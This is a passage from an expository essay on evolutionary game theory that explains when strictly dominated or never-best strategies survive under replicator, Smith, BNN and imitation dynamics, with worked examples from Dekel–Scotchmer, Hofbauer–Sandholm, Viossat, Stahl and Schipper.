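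So far, each player inherits A, B, C or D. If we add a few players who inherit the even mix, choosing A, B or C with equal probability, D dies out however the other shares change. The mixers' average payoff is at least 1.5% higher than D's in every generation, so the ratio of D players to mixers at least halves every 47 generations.

Adding the mix makes a difference even though A, B and C were already present, because the pure types and the mixers average their payoffs differently. In the table's starting population, A earns 0.895, B 2.031 and C 0.394. The mixers as a group earn the arithmetic mean of these payoffs, about 1.107, which is more than D's 1.089.

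We can track A, B and C together by the geometric mean of their shares, which is the cube root of the shares' product. Every generation, a type's share is multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. The geometric mean of the three shares is therefore multiplied by the geometric mean of their payoffs, about 0.894 here, and divided by the same average. By this measure, the three pure types together lose ground to D, the mixer.

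A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the gap widens as the numbers become more uneven. A single payoff near zero can pull the geometric mean close to zero, however large the others are. At the centre, A, B and C all earn the same payoff, so the two means are equal and both exceed D's payoff. Near the edge, the payoffs are very uneven, so the geometric mean falls below D's payoff.

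Taylor and Jonker describe a similar problem for groups of pure types. In one of their games, a group containing type 1 and type 2 players in the ratio 18 to 17 earns more on average than the rest of the population. But type 2 does better than type 1, so the ratio shifts, and the population eventually returns to its old equilibrium. The group could use its advantage only if type 2 players passed some of their extra offspring to type 1 to preserve the ratio. Mixers do this automatically, because a mixer who wins by playing B has extra offspring who are as likely to play A or C as B.

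Dekel and Scotchmer's Proposition 2 generalizes this. If players can inherit any mixed strategy, and the initial population includes players with strategies close to every possible one, then the total probability that the population plays a never-fittest strategy goes to zero.

The proof compares each mixed strategy that uses D with a rival that replaces D with the even mix of A, B and C. If a player chooses A 70% of the time and D 30% of the time, the rival chooses A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The rival does better against every population. Because there are infinitely many possible mixtures, any single one may have no measurable share of the population, so the proof compares small neighbourhoods of similar strategies. A finite number of neighbourhoods covers every strategy that plays D with more than some chosen probability, and each has a neighbourhood of better rivals that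 outgrows it. Since the chosen probability can be as small as we like, D disappears from play.

Proposition 3 applies the argument repeatedly until only rationalizable strategies remain. Dekel and Scotchmer add a version of Proposition 2 for populations that start with a finite number of mixed strategies drawn at random. If enough are drawn, they will very probably include the necessary rivals, and the never-fittest strategy becomes arbitrarily rare.

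In these results, survival depends on what offspring can inherit. Both cases have the same payoff table and the same rule that success brings more offspring.

### How the length of a step matters

Continuous time removes D even when players inherit only pure strategies. To see why, suppose that in a step of length δ, a strategy with payoff π grows by a factor of 1 + δπ before we divide by the population's total growth. The logarithm of this factor is approximately

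δπ − δ²π²/2.

The even mix's advantage over D comes from the first term and shrinks in proportion to δ, while the penalty for uneven payoffs comes from the second term and shrinks in proportion to δ². Halving the step therefore halves the advantage but cuts the penalty to about a quarter. When the steps are short enough, the advantage exceeds the penalty, even though there are more of them.

A short step has the same effect as a large background fitness, meaning the offspring everyone has regardless of the game. Adding *c* to every payoff changes the shares exactly as a step of 1/*c* would. As Viossat points out, Dekel and Scotchmer set background fitness to zero, so reproduction in their model depends entirely on the game.

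To find out how much background fitness stops the spiral, consider the game without D when almost everyone plays A. Each generation, B grows by a factor of (2.35 + *c*)/(1 + *c*), while C changes by a factor of *c*/(1 + *c*). Over a full cycle, each strategy spends time in both positions. Rare strategies gain overall, and the population moves away from the edge, if the product of the two factors is greater than 1:

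(1 + *c*)² < *c*(2.35 + *c*).

This simplifies to 1 < 0.35*c*, so *c* must exceed about 2.86. The linear approximation around the centre gives the same threshold. Above this threshold, the centre is locally stable, and a population that starts close enough to it settles there and D dies out.

A higher background fitness, with *c* above about 27, is enough to eliminate D from every starting point where A, B and C are all present. At those values, the geometric mean of the payoffs to A, B and C is higher than D's payoff in every possible population. Smaller values of *c* may also be enough.

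Cabrales and Sobel (1992), in *On the limit points of discrete selection dynamics*, showed that for any given game, selection in discrete steps removes strictly dominated strategies if it is slow enough. Cabrales (2000), in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, adds that under such slow selection, any state the population keeps returning to is a best reply to the average of past play, which is a weaker property than being a best reply to the current population.

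Overlapping generations also slow selection. Viossat reports that Björnerstedt and co-authors studied populations in which only some individuals die and reproduce at each step, and found that enough overlap eliminates the strictly dominated strategies of a given game. Replacing a fraction τ of the population with its offspring at each step is equivalent to a background fitness of 1/τ − 1. In Dekel and Scotchmer's game, the centre becomes stable when each step replaces less than about 26% of the population, and the simple argument guarantees D's extinction when each step replaces less than about 3.6%.

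Slow selection can still leave a never-fittest strategy in place, though in this family of games that strategy can earn only slightly less than the even mix. Slow enough selection removes D from any given game, but for any given speed, there is another game in which a strategy like D survives. With a background fitness of 100, for instance, we could lower the winning payoff to 2.005. The population still spirals outward, and a D that earns 1.0015 against the other three survives, although the even mix earns about 1.0017.

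### Discrete time can also remove D

Dekel and Scotchmer's example depends crucially on how growth varies with payoff, and discrete time is only one way to produce that relationship. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three rules that all approach the replicator dynamics as the steps become short. The rules are reproduction in separate generations, copying in proportion to the difference in payoff, and a learning algorithm called exponential weights, which multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(δπ) at each step and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

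Falniowski and Mertikopoulos tested the rules on games with two choices in which each choice becomes less attractive as more players make it, like two roads that can get congested. In continuous time, these populations always settle at the equilibrium. With long steps, some became chaotic, in the sense that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating again.

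| Rule | Growth factor for payoff π | D with long steps | Two-road game with long steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate generations | (1 + δπ) ÷ (1 + δ × average) | can survive | always settles |
| Copying | 1 + δ(π − average) | can survive | may settle, become unstable or become chaotic, depending on the equilibrium |
| Exponential weights | proportional to e^(δπ) | always dies out | becomes unstable and usually chaotic |

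The growth factors explain the column for D. Under exponential weights, the logarithm of a strategy's growth factor is a linear function of its payoff, so arithmetic mean payoffs determine the outcome even when steps are long. The elimination proof then works exactly as in continuous time, and D disappears even if A, B and C fluctuate chaotically. Under the other two rules, the logarithm is a concave function of payoff, so uneven payoffs lower a strategy's growth for a given mean.

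So whether a process eliminates dominated strategies is a separate question from whether it converges to equilibrium. Exponential weights always remove D and separate generations allow it to survive, even though separate generations give the most orderly behaviour in the two-road game and exponential weights the least.

The earlier example of wet and dry years showed that a dominated strategy can also survive in continuous time if the curve from payoff to growth is not convex. If the growth rate is the logarithm of the payoff, for example, uneven payoffs reduce growth as much in continuous time as they do across separate generations. Viossat describes a game by Hofbauer and Weibull in which the population's own cycling replaces the weather. Like Dekel and Scotchmer's game, it adds a dominated fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors, and for suitable payoffs that strategy survives from many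 starting points. Continuous time therefore guarantees that dominated pure strategies die out only if the curve is convex, which includes the straight line that applies when payoffs already measure growth.

### How much this says about real populations

Dekel and Scotchmer conclude that biological evolution does not guarantee the survival of the fittest when the fittest strategy depends on what others do. They distinguish this from the familiar point that selection may stop at a local optimum. In their game, D survives even though every generation contains a better strategy that is spreading faster than D, so the population already has the variation it would need to improve.

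The game disproves the claim that selection among inherited strategies must leave only best replies regardless of how inheritance and timing work. The proof doesn't show how often real populations meet the game's conditions, which has to be determined empirically.

The most demanding condition is that the game must strongly affect reproduction. At the threshold of *c* = 2.86, a loser has 2.86 offspring and a winner has 5.21, about 1.8 times as many. A contest over mates in a species that breeds once might have an effect this large, but a contest over one meal probably would not, especially in a long-lived species with overlapping generations.

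Some animals' mating behaviour resembles rock-paper-scissors. In many species, territorial males coexist with "sneaker" males that look and behave like females. *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (Sinervo and Lively) applies an evolutionary model to a mating system with three male types. Such a system makes Dekel and Scotchmer's basic cycle biologically plausible, but evidence for D would require a fourth type that does worse than some other type in every population and still persists.

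In an infinitely large population, D would survive even with a much larger disadvantage. In the original game, the even mix beats D by only about 1.5% when D is rare. Suppose instead that D earned 1.01 against the other three strategies, almost 10% less than the mix. D's share would fall while two of the others were common. But as the population spirals outward, it spends longer and longer periods almost uniform, and during these D's share would grow by about 1% per generation.

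Finite populations can't follow the spiral indefinitely. In a population of a million near half A and half D, C's share falls to an eleventh of its previous value each generation, so even if C starts at half a million, it is likely to be gone after about six generations. B then replaces A, and with no C left to replace B, the population stays at about half B and half D. D survives, but for a simpler reason than the one in the proof. It is now as fit as B, the only other strategy left.

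Taken literally, the payoffs would also make the population shrink by almost half each generation, because the average is 0.55 offspring. Doubling every payoff avoids this without changing the shares. Adding the same number to every payoff, however, would weaken selection, because it adds background fitness. It matters for D that losers have few offspring compared with winners.

The example matters for economics only if payoffs also describe what people want and successful behaviour spreads in a similar way. Dekel and Scotchmer suggest that children might follow their parents' way of life, or that people might learn from experience. They say a learning process would need three features, which they consider plausible. People must move towards strategies that do better than average, even if these are not the best. They must not completely abandon strategies that do worse than average, and the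 best reply must be able to change along the way.

Copying in discrete rounds has these features, but only if many players switch in each round. In the game without D, the population spirals outward under the copying rule when δ is above about a quarter. At that speed, a player earning the lowest possible payoff who meets one earning the highest would switch with a probability of about 0.6. This might describe traders who all review their strategies on the same day and copy the most recent winner. If only a few people review their strategies on any one day, the process is much closer to continuous time.

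Random disturbances don't by themselves protect D. Cabrales studied replicator dynamics in continuous time, with shocks that affect everyone using a strategy and with newcomers who choose at random. Without newcomers, strategies that fail repeated deletion die out with probability one, provided that all strategies are present at the start and the shocks are small enough. With a small inflow of newcomers, the expected share of these strategies eventually becomes small, although a run of good luck can make one of them more common for a while.

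## Survival when new strategies can enter or rare ones are favoured

Inheritance and plain copying reliably remove any strategy that earns less than some single other strategy against every population. The survivor in Dekel and Scotchmer's game is not an exception, because only a mixture of strategies dominated it. But people can also try strategies that nobody around them uses, or be selective about whom they copy. In *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) proved that when unused strategies can enter, a strategy can survive even though another pure strategy always earns more.

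### Four conditions on how people revise

In these models, people occasionally review their strategy, and time is continuous. Four well-known rules differ in what a person does at a review:

| Dynamic | What a person does when reviewing |
|---|---|
| Replicator | meets someone at random, and copies them with a probability proportional to how much better their strategy is doing |
| Smith | picks a strategy at random from the full list, and switches with a probability proportional to how much better it is doing than their own |
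| Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) | picks a strategy at random from the full list, and switches with a probability proportional to how far it beats the population average |
| Best response | switches to a best reply to the current population |

Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem covers every dynamic that meets four conditions, whatever its exact formula.

A dynamic is continuous if a small change in payoffs or strategy shares causes only a small change in how the population moves. The best-response dynamic is not continuous, because a tiny change in payoffs can redirect everyone who is revising their strategy. It also removes every strictly dominated strategy, since nobody switches to one. Hofbauer and Sandholm consider continuity realistic because only people with extremely accurate information could follow a discontinuous rule.

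Positive correlation requires strategies with higher payoffs to grow faster, on the whole. Whenever the population shares are changing, the sum of each share's rate of change times that strategy's payoff must be positive, so the average payoff would rise if payoffs stayed at their current values. This rules out cases where bad strategies survive only because random mutation keeps reintroducing them.

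Nash stationarity requires that the population stop changing only at a Nash equilibrium. Innovation requires that, away from equilibrium, people start using any unused strategy that is a best reply. The replicator dynamics fail both conditions, because an all-Rock population never changes even though Paper beats Rock.

For any dynamic that meets all four conditions, there is a game in which a strategy strictly dominated by another pure strategy keeps its share above some positive level forever. This happens from all starting points except those in a set that can be made as small as we like. The theorem doesn't imply that dominated strategies survive in most games.

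A dominated strategy can survive under these dynamics only if play never settles. If the population converged, its limit would be a resting point and therefore a Nash equilibrium, where nobody plays a dominated strategy. While the population keeps moving, payoffs keep changing, and people switch to strategies that are doing well at the moment. These can include a dominated strategy, even though it is never the best.

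### The feeble twin

The proof for the Smith and BNN dynamics starts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts more points than a win adds, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss. Under either dynamic, the population moves away from equal shares of the three strategies and settles into a repeating cycle.

The next step adds Twin, an exact copy of Scissors. People who pick from the full list are as likely to choose Twin as Scissors, however many already play each. Players also leave the two strategies at the same rate, because the payoffs are the same. Suppose 30% of people play Scissors and 10% play Twin, and 5% of each group leaves while equal numbers join each. The gap then shrinks from 20 percentage points to 19. It keeps shrinking as the population cycles, until the two shares are equal.

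Finally, Hofbauer and Sandholm subtract a small amount *d* from everything Twin earns. This "feeble twin" is strictly dominated, since Scissors earns exactly *d* more against every population. But the pull towards equal shares remains, and a small enough *d* shifts the cycle only slightly, so Twin survives. In the symmetric version of the game, its share rises above one sixth again and again. They can replace one sixth with any number below one half by making the game asymmetric, so that Scissors is more common at equilibrium.

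For example, suppose *d* = 0.1 and the population is 20% Rock, 70% Paper, 9% Scissors and 1% Twin. Scissors earns 0.3, Twin 0.2, Paper 0 and Rock −1.3. Under the Smith dynamic, Twin gains about 83 players for every 100 that Scissors gains. Since Twin started with a ninth as many players, its per-capita growth rate is more than seven times that of Scissors. Under the replicator dynamics, the per-capita rates would be 0.43 for Twin and 0.53 for Scissors, so Twin's numbers would shrink relative to those of Scissors.

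Mertikopoulos and Viossat trace this advantage to innovation and continuity. Innovation requires an unused best reply to start growing from nothing, so its per-capita growth rate is infinite. Continuity then requires a rare strategy that is almost a best reply to have a very high per-capita growth rate too, which can outweigh a small disadvantage in payoff.

To cover all dynamics that meet the four conditions, the proof needs a game in which every one of them cycles. Hofbauer and Sandholm built one with three strategies, called the hypnodisk game. Each point in a triangle represents a population, with equal shares at the centre. Near the centre, each strategy's payoff rises with its own share, so common strategies do best and positive correlation pushes the population outward. Far from the centre, a strategy's payoff falls as its share rises, so the population moves inward. In the ring between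 these regions, the payoffs change smoothly from one pattern to the other and there is no equilibrium. The population enters the ring and circles there forever.

When a twin of Scissors is added to this game, showing that it survives takes one more argument, because a dynamic in the general class might be biased against Twin, and the two shares need not become equal. If the population circled indefinitely with nobody playing Twin, it would reach a point where Scissors, and therefore Twin, was a best reply, and innovation would then bring Twin in. Twin therefore keeps a positive share, though the theorem doesn't give its size. This remains true if Twin's payoffs are lowered slightly.

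The hypnodisk game is artificial, and its payoffs are not simple averages over random encounters. Hofbauer and Sandholm reply that such payoffs are common in applications, including models of road traffic in which delays rise faster and faster as cars are added. They expect that in any game where one of these dynamics fails to settle, a dominated strategy could be added that would survive.

### How much worse the survivor can be

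The proofs establish survival only for a small enough *d*. To find out how small, Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the cycles numerically for the game with payoffs of 1, 0 and −2. The table shows the largest *d* at which Twin's share keeps returning to a given level.

| Twin's recurring share | BNN | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| at least 10% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| at least 5% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| at least 1% | 0.22 | 0.66 |

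Under the Smith dynamic, Twin can lose almost a third of the value of a win in every encounter and still keep returning to 10% of the population. It does less well under BNN because players then switch only to strategies that beat the population average. Suppose the average payoff is 0, Rock earns −1 and Twin earns −0.2. A Rock player might switch to Twin under the Smith dynamic but not under BNN.

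Hofbauer and Sandholm also examined the logit dynamic, a continuous approximation to the best-response dynamic. People choose each strategy with probability proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η measures how noisy their choices are. Since Twin always earns *d* less than Scissors, people choose it e^(−d/η) times as often, and the ratio of the two shares approaches this value. With η = 0.05, Twin ends up with 37% as many players as Scissors if *d* is 0.05, but under 2% as many if *d* is 0.2.

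If choices are nearly exact but *d* is much smaller than the noise, Scissors and Twin attract almost equal numbers of players, and each repeatedly reaches nearly two sevenths of the population. So dominated strategies can remain common even when people almost always choose something very close to the best. The logit dynamic does not satisfy Nash stationarity, and Twin would keep its share relative to Scissors under this dynamic even if the population came to rest.

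### Mostly copying, with a little direct evaluation

The replicator dynamics always remove the feeble twin, but this depends on people never evaluating an unused strategy directly. Hofbauer and Sandholm combined 90% of the replicator rule with 10% of the Smith rule, in a game where a win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1.1. With an exact twin, almost every starting point led to a cycle in which Scissors and Twin were equally common. When they made Twin slightly worse than Scissors, the cycle moved a little and Twin survived.

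Under pure copying, exact twins keep their starting ratio because each attracts newcomers in proportion to its size. Copying does nothing to offset a penalty on Twin, so even the smallest one eventually eliminates it. Direct evaluation adds newcomers at a rate that does not depend on how many people already play Twin. In the population used above, with *d* = 0.1 and the new payoffs, Twin's per-capita growth rate under the combined rule is about 4.5, compared with 1.0 for Scissors.

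The elimination theorem for copying is therefore an unreliable guide to human behaviour. It applies only when people always copy, and a population can reach the opposite outcome if one review in ten works differently.

### Copying that favours rare or common strategies

Innovation isn't necessary for survival either. Mertikopoulos and Viossat separate imitation into finding someone to copy and deciding whether to copy them. In the standard models, people consider each strategy exactly as often as others play it. This is natural for inheritance, where the equation originated, but people who imitate may choose whom to copy in other ways.

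For example, someone who meets a person with the same strategy as their own may learn little from them and look for someone else. Suppose people try up to *m* times to find a person who plays differently, and then adopt that person's strategy with a probability proportional to its payoff. There are only two strategies, with constant payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂, and *u*₂ is lower. If *m* = 2 and the shares are *x*₁ and *x*₂, then

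flow from 1 to 2 = *x*₁ × *x*₂(1 + *x*₁) × *u*₂

flow from 2 to 1 = *x*₂ × *x*₁(1 + *x*₂) × *u*₁.

The terms in brackets reflect the second attempt, which people need more often when their own strategy is common. The flows balance when *u*₂/*u*₁ = (1 + *x*₂)/(1 + *x*₁). Strategy 2 ends up with a third of the population if its payoff is 80% of strategy 1's, and a fifth if its payoff is two thirds of strategy 1's.

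When strategy 2 is very rare, almost everyone who plays strategy 1 has to look twice, which doubles their chance of finding a strategy 2 player. Strategy 2 therefore survives if its payoff is more than half of strategy 1's. If people can look up to *m* times, it survives if its payoff is more than 1/*m* of strategy 1's. With up to four looks, a strategy with half the other's payoff is still played by about 26% of the population.

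Other ways of choosing whom to copy favour common strategies. For example, people might meet several others and consider only the strategy that most of them use. Under this rule, the inferior strategy in the two-strategy game takes over the whole population if it starts with a clear majority and its disadvantage is small enough.

These examples are simple partly because they assume that people adopt strategies without comparing them to their own, which Mertikopoulos and Viossat acknowledge is debatable. Some people switch from the better strategy to the worse one, so the share using each strategy can stop changing even while people keep switching in both directions. In a two-strategy game where people switch only when the other strategy is doing better, the worse strategy dies out.

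The main theorem therefore deals with people who do compare payoffs. It uses the hypnodisk game with a feeble twin, where the population keeps cycling. If people's search for someone to imitate favours rare strategies, then for any number below one half there are games in which the dominated strategy's share stays above that number. If the search favours common strategies, the same is true for any number below one, but only from some starting points.

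Changes in the environment can also cause cycling. In one simulation, the environment alternated between two states. Strategy 1 had a payoff of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, strategy 2 had the reverse, and strategy 3's payoff was always slightly lower than strategy 2's. Each agent tried up to four times to find another with a different strategy, and switched only if that strategy was doing better. Strategy 3 averaged about 20% of the population when its payoff was 0.05 lower than strategy 2's, and about 10% when it was 0.1 lower.

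### Similar strategies and other ways of scoring

Selective copying does not always allow dominated strategies to survive. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2024) models people who are more likely to compare their strategy with similar ones. Commuters, for example, may compare bus routes with each other more often than they compare buses with cars. A strategy that does well overall can then decline because it does poorly among similar strategies. Nachbar's theorem assumes that higher payoffs always bring faster growth, so its assumption fails here.

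Strictly dominated strategies still die out in this model, and how fast they do so depends on whether the dominating strategy is similar or dissimilar to them. They probably die out because the bias follows a fixed grouping of strategies, and so gives rare strategies no general advantage.

A more radical change is to replace the payoff itself. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, interpret the replicator equation as the reasoning of one agent who plans against a simulated opponent. The agent treats each strategy as a hypothesis about the opponent, and reads its payoffs as the number of times each of the opponent's actions should occur. The strategy's score is the logarithm of the probability of those occurrences:

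score of strategy *i* = Σ (payoff of *i* against action *k*) × ln(probability of action *k*).

These logarithms are negative, so larger payoffs produce lower scores. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3 or 0 and defecting earns 5 or 1. If the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating scores −2.08 and defecting scores −4.16. Cooperation therefore takes over, although defection strictly dominates it. In games where cooperation is the dominant strategy, the same rule leads to mutual defection.

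Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that this scoring always eliminates a strictly dominant strategy. They argue that this matters wherever learning approximates Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. But the result depends on an unusual use of payoffs, so it does not show dominated strategies surviving in a process that rewards higher payoffs.

### When every equilibrium strategy dies out

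Selection can also remove the strategies that game theory recommends while keeping others that are not dominated. Here the recommended strategies are those used in a correlated equilibrium, a more permissive standard than Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of strategies from a known distribution and privately tells each player which one to use, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Drivers who follow a traffic light are an example. Some learning procedures lead average play towards the set of correlated equilibria, but evolution does not always do so.

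Viossat (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium*, showed that it need not. One game in his family has these payoffs:

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Strategy 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

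The only correlated equilibrium is for both players to use strategy 4. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 form a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by ten times as much as a win raises it. Under the replicator dynamics, if strategy 4 and one of the other three start out rare, the population cycles ever closer to states in which two of the four strategies, including strategy 4, are absent.

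Strategy 4 earns about −0.25 there. When only two of the other strategies are common, the population average is never below −0.225, so strategy 4's share keeps shrinking until it disappears. Strategy 4 would do better than average if strategies 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, but the population moves away from that state.

The same thing happens under the best-response and BNN dynamics, and under many others, for suitable payoffs. It also happens in all games with sufficiently similar payoffs, so it doesn't depend on exact payoff values. For the replicator and best-response dynamics, Viossat proved that it can still happen when some players use mixed strategies. In Dekel and Scotchmer's game, by contrast, adding the right mixture removed the never-fittest strategy.

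The surviving strategies, 1, 2 and 3, are each a best reply to one of the others, so none of them is never-fittest. The result therefore counts against the claim that selection leads to equilibrium, but not against the claim that it removes strategies no rational player would use. Viossat also notes that the equilibrium is stable, so a population that starts with almost everyone using strategy 4 stays that way. The outcome thus depends on the initial mix of strategies.

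### People who notice that a strategy is dominated

Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people won't play a strategy they know to be dominated, but argue that we can't assume they know. Someone who knew that Twin always earned less than Scissors would have no reason to play Twin. But in a large game with many participants, people may not know what every strategy would earn in every possible population, or be able to make all the necessary comparisons. The survival of dominated strategies is therefore not clear evidence that these models describe people badly.

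A driver in a large city, for example, might switch to a neighbour's route after learning that it was faster today, but never discover that a third route is always two minutes faster than the neighbour's. In a game with four strategies and published payoffs, it would be hard to explain why a player failed to notice that one strategy always does better than another.

The Smith dynamic already includes some learning about dominance, since Twin players who consider Scissors sometimes switch to it and Scissors players never switch to Twin. Twin survives because Rock and Paper players keep switching to it when it does better than their current strategy, without checking whether Scissors does better still. If everyone compared all the strategies at each review and chose the best, nobody would switch to Twin and it would die out.

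## Whether players who optimize drive out players who do not

A few players who always choose the best option might eliminate inferior strategies, such as the feeble twin, by out-earning the others and multiplying. Testing this requires a model in which selection acts on decision rules instead of single strategies. A rule can be as simple as "always play D", or it can make a player's choice depend on what others did last period.

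### Optimizers who all switch together

Dekel and Scotchmer tested the idea in their own four-strategy game, where each player inherits one of two rules. Some players always play D, which is never the fittest strategy. The others, whom the paper calls optimizers, play a best reply to last period's population, so if they start together they cycle through A, B and C in step.

Let *d* be the share of D-players. A D-player earns 1.1 against an optimizer and nothing against another D-player. An optimizer ties with every other optimizer, earning 1, and earns 0.1 against a D-player. So

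payoff to a D-player = 1.1(1 − *d*)

payoff to an optimizer = (1 − *d*) + 0.1*d* = 1 − 0.9*d*.

D-players do better when they are fewer than half the population and worse when they are more than half. At one half, both types earn 0.55. Putting these payoffs into the replicator rule gives

next *d* = 1.1*d* ÷ (1 + 0.2*d*),

which moves steadily towards one half from any mixed starting point. If D-players start at 1%, they reach 25% after about 41 generations.

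Suppose half the population are D-players and the optimizers all played A last period. B would earn 1.225 against that population, as in the original game, so every optimizer switches to B. Because they all switch at once, each meets B-players in place of the A-players it expected, and earns 0.55. The best reply is now C, and since D is never a best reply, nobody in this population ever plays a best reply to what the others are currently playing.

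In a learning model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, a population made up entirely of such optimizers eventually plays only rationalizable strategies. In Dekel and Scotchmer's example, a small group of D-players is enough to make this conclusion fail.

They also claim that D survives however short the periods are. D's survival in their original game depended on long steps, but here the two payoffs are equal at one half whatever the length of the step. The claim assumes, however, that every optimizer still reconsiders in every period, and D survives in the example because the optimizers all act together. If only a tenth of them reconsidered in each period, they would soon be spread fairly evenly over A, B and C. They would then earn more than 1.1 on average against one another, and D would die out.

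### Optimizers who predict other optimizers

An obvious reply is that these optimizers aren't very good at optimizing. A player who foresaw that the others were about to switch to B would play C and earn 1.225 while everyone else earned 0.55. Players who predicted the switch this way would more than double their share in a generation.

As predictors became more common, the behavior they had to predict would also change. Suppose they assume that everyone except the D-players follows the old rule. If they replaced the old optimizers, they would all skip ahead to the same strategy, tie with one another, and let D rise back to one half. To avoid this, they have to anticipate each other too, for example by spreading evenly over A, B and C. As a group they then earn as much as the even mix, which eliminates D.

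So the reply works in this game if prediction is accurate enough and doesn't reduce the predictors' offspring. But the predictors' margin over D-players is only about 0.017 + 0.083*d*. If the effort of predicting reduced each predictor's offspring by 0.05, D-players would settle at 40% of the population. Players who inherited the even mix would avoid this loss and displace both the predictors and the D-players.

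Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, found something similar in a general model of two-player games. His "dumb" players always take the same action. Players at the first level of smartness know how common each dumb type is, and avoid any action that could not be a best reply given that knowledge. Players at the second level also know what first-level players will do, and so on, but players at the same level cannot anticipate each other. When several actions remain reasonable, each player follows an inherited ranking of them, so selection can act on the rankings too.

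When only one action is rationalizable, everyone ends up playing it. Dumb players who always play that action then earn the same as smart ones, and no level of smartness disappears. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". The same holds in games with several rationalizable actions if play settles down. If play never settles, dumb players still can't die out as long as smartness has a highest level. Smart players at the lower levels often do what a dumb type does, so they can't flourish while all the dumb types vanish. Stahl left open whether ever-smarter types could take over if smartness had no upper limit and play never settled. If maintaining each level reduces a player's payoff more than maintaining the one below, and the reduction eventually exceeds any possible gain, the smartest types die out.

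Stahl also proved that actions which are not rationalizable disappear if selection is slow and the population includes a dumb type for every action. This is consistent with Dekel and Scotchmer's example, where the only simple players are D-players. If a few players who always play A, B or C joined them and selection was slow enough, D would die out even if the optimizers switched in unison. Dekel and Scotchmer's claim about short periods therefore also depends on which rules players can inherit.

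A single fixed game may give smart players too little chance to use their ability. Stahl agreed that, across many games, they would probably beat dumb players who took the same action in every game, but he thought this comparison unfair because even simple animals respond differently to different objects. If there are 20 possible games with two actions each, a dumb player could inherit one action for each game. There are 2²⁰ such types, just over a million, and one of them takes the right action in every game. Smartness has a clearer advantage when new games keep appearing, because no inherited list can cover them all. Even then, Stahl doubted that more smartness would always be better, since dumb players might sort games into a few broad categories and lose little.

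Mohlin (2009) studied the evolution of similar levels of reasoning, including cases in which players can partly observe how sophisticated their opponents are. He found that several fairly unsophisticated types coexist under assumptions he considers plausible. This fits experiments in which people facing an unfamiliar game reason only a few steps ahead instead of playing a Nash equilibrium.

### Imitators who beat optimizers in a shared market

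Better prediction helps only if a player can use it profitably. In some games, a player who predicts perfectly still does worse than a stubborn rival. In *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, Schipper (2005) tried to prove Friedman's claim that the firms that survive competition behave like profit maximizers, but found a counterexample.

In a Cournot market, a few firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Schipper's optimizers choose the most profitable output given what the others produced last period. His imitators copy the output of whichever firm earned the most. Each firm has only some chance of revising its output in any period, so the optimizers don't all switch together. Firms also occasionally make mistakes.

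For example, suppose one firm optimizes and the other imitates, the price is 20 minus their total output, and producing *q* units costs *q*²/2. The optimizer's most profitable output is a third of the difference between 20 and the imitator's output.

| Situation | Imitator's output | Optimizer's output | Price | Imitator's profit | Optimizer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 10 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
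| Imitator raises output by mistake | 8 | 5 | 7 | 24 | 22.5 |
| Optimizer adjusts | 8 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 24 |
| Optimizer matches the imitator instead | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The mistake costs the imitator 13.5, but the optimizer loses even more. Since the imitator only compares itself with its rival, it has no reason to go back. The optimizer's best response is then to produce less, which raises the price and helps the imitator more than the optimizer. A mistake in the other direction does not last. If the imitator cut its output to 2, it would earn 24 while the optimizer earned 52.5, and it would copy the optimizer's 5 units at its next opportunity.

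Schipper proved that imitators never earn less than optimizers once outputs settle, and that the two earn the same only at the Nash equilibrium. For suitable demand and costs, including those in the table, a single mistake can permanently move the market away from that equilibrium. When mistakes are rare, imitators therefore earn more than optimizers in the long run.

Schipper considered whether smarter optimizers would do better. Remembering more of the past would probably only slow their adjustment. Forecasting the imitator's output wouldn't help either, because the best reply to 8 units is still 4. The optimizer could close the gap by producing 8 units itself, but it would then earn no profit. Schipper describes imitation as a kind of commitment that an optimizer would not want to make, because it would reduce the firm's earnings even as it improved its relative position. Imitators that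 remembered earlier periods could lose this advantage, because they might notice that their profits had fallen and return to their old output.

This refutes Friedman's claim for firms that compete in the same market, where selection favours whoever earns more than its immediate rivals. But imitators would not necessarily spread through an economy with many separate markets. In the market above, two imitators would produce until the price equalled the cost of one more unit, earning about 22 each, while two optimizers would earn 37.5 each. If the imitator earned 32 and the optimizer 24 in every mixed pair, an optimizer would earn more than an imitator against either kind of rival. Selection across all the markets would then favour optimizers, even though they earned less than their rivals in every mixed market.

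### How far a clever opponent can get ahead

Schipper's optimizers look only one period back. An opponent who fully understood imitation might be able to exploit it, and *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) works out when this is possible. The idea came from an experiment in which people played a two-firm Cournot game against computer programs and easily beat all of them except the one that imitated the more successful player.

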